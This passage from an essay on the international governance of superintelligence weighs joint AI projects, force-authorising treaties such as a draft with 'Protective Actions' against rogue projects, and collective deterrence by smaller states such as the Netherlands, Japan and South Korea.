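If potential attackers jointly ran the leading project, they would have little reason to bomb it. Bostrom compares two models, CERN and Intelsat. CERN is a European physics laboratory funded jointly by governments. An AI version would be slow to set up, and its staff, drawn from many countries, could leak or steal its work. Intelsat was a satellite consortium in which a country's votes largely reflected how much it invested in and used the system. The Soviet Union responded by setting up a competitor, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries. Neither model prevents a member from keeping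 a national project in reserve.

To work as a monopoly, a joint project would need a ban on other projects. Rendall and colleagues think such proposals face the same obstacles the Baruch plan faced, and doubt that states could verify compliance.

Agreement should be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. They could therefore promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The winner would have no incentive to share, so the promise would have to be binding before either side won. Nobody has shown how to make such a promise binding between two great powers.

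### Treaties that authorise force

Some proposals would enforce a treaty by attacking projects that break it, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. He wrote in Time that governments should fear a violated moratorium more than a shooting war between nations. Scher and colleagues turn the idea into a legal text. Article XII of their draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has signed. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft sets several conditions:

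- Force is a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency.
- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and targets, and say what would make it stop.
- It may not annex territory, change the government or take resources, and it must stop once the threat has gone.
- Other members may not retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.
- An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards.

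The case for these powers starts from the difficulty of enforcing any ban. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a voluntary moratorium, say that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that written rules could limit abuse. A host would at least know what to avoid, and could show inspectors that it was complying. Under MAIM, by contrast, each rival decides for itself which projects are intolerable.

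*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that such powers may be unnecessary. If leaders understood how dangerous a race was for everyone, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to deter them. That may be true of leaders who see this danger, but Scher and colleagues want force available against those who wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them.

The danger for a weak host is that Article XII gives stronger states a licence to attack it. A member needs "credible evidence" to attack, but not the Council's prior approval. If the United States or China carried out the attack, that country would help review its own conduct. The host and any allies that had signed would have promised not to retaliate, so a mistaken attack could meet no resistance. Countries that never signed could still retaliate, but they would face force under rules they had not accepted, and a treaty cannot normally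 impose obligations on a state without its consent.

One of the draft's precedents is Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq to degrade its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. The case is a warning that evidence about a foreign weapons programme can be wrong, because American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

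A small state could reasonably ask for changes before it signed. It might insist that someone other than the attacker judge the evidence first, and that it be allowed to clear itself by inviting inspectors. The draft agreement requires the Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, so either the United States or China could block one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

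### Could smaller powers deter an attack together?

Several weak states might together deter an attack that none could deter alone. The weak host can inflict damage of only 10, so even certain retaliation would fall short of the 12 needed to deter an attack. Three such countries, each with a 50 per cent chance of retaliating, would bring the expected damage to 15. If each country's chance fell below 40 per cent, the attack would be worthwhile again. That could easily happen, because each would prefer to leave retaliation to the others.

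Economic threats suit joint deterrence better than military threats do. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all supply machines, materials or memory that makers of advanced chips would struggle to replace. A joint threat to stop supplying any country that bombed a member's data centre would be more frightening than a Dutch threat alone, and the attacker would find it harder to punish all three countries at once. The members could make the threat more credible by passing the necessary export laws in advance.

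They could also run a project together, with a data centre and a copy of the weights in each country. An attacker would then have to strike several countries to stop it, which would lower q and give more states a reason to retaliate. In Europe, one or two of those states could have nuclear weapons. France and Britain declared in July 2025 that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both of them, but the loss of a data centre is very unlikely to count as such a threat.

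A more ambitious idea is for European countries to jointly deter the United States and China, the leaders in AI. They would announce in advance which kinds of AI development they would act to stop, and press both countries to put most advanced computing under international control. Each participating country could then help to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. Europe has some leverage through chip-making equipment, and an early announcement would be less alarming than an ultimatum in a crisis. But European countries depend on American chips and, in most cases, American military protection. Threatening to sabotage American data centres would put both at risk, and the US government would probably not believe the threat.
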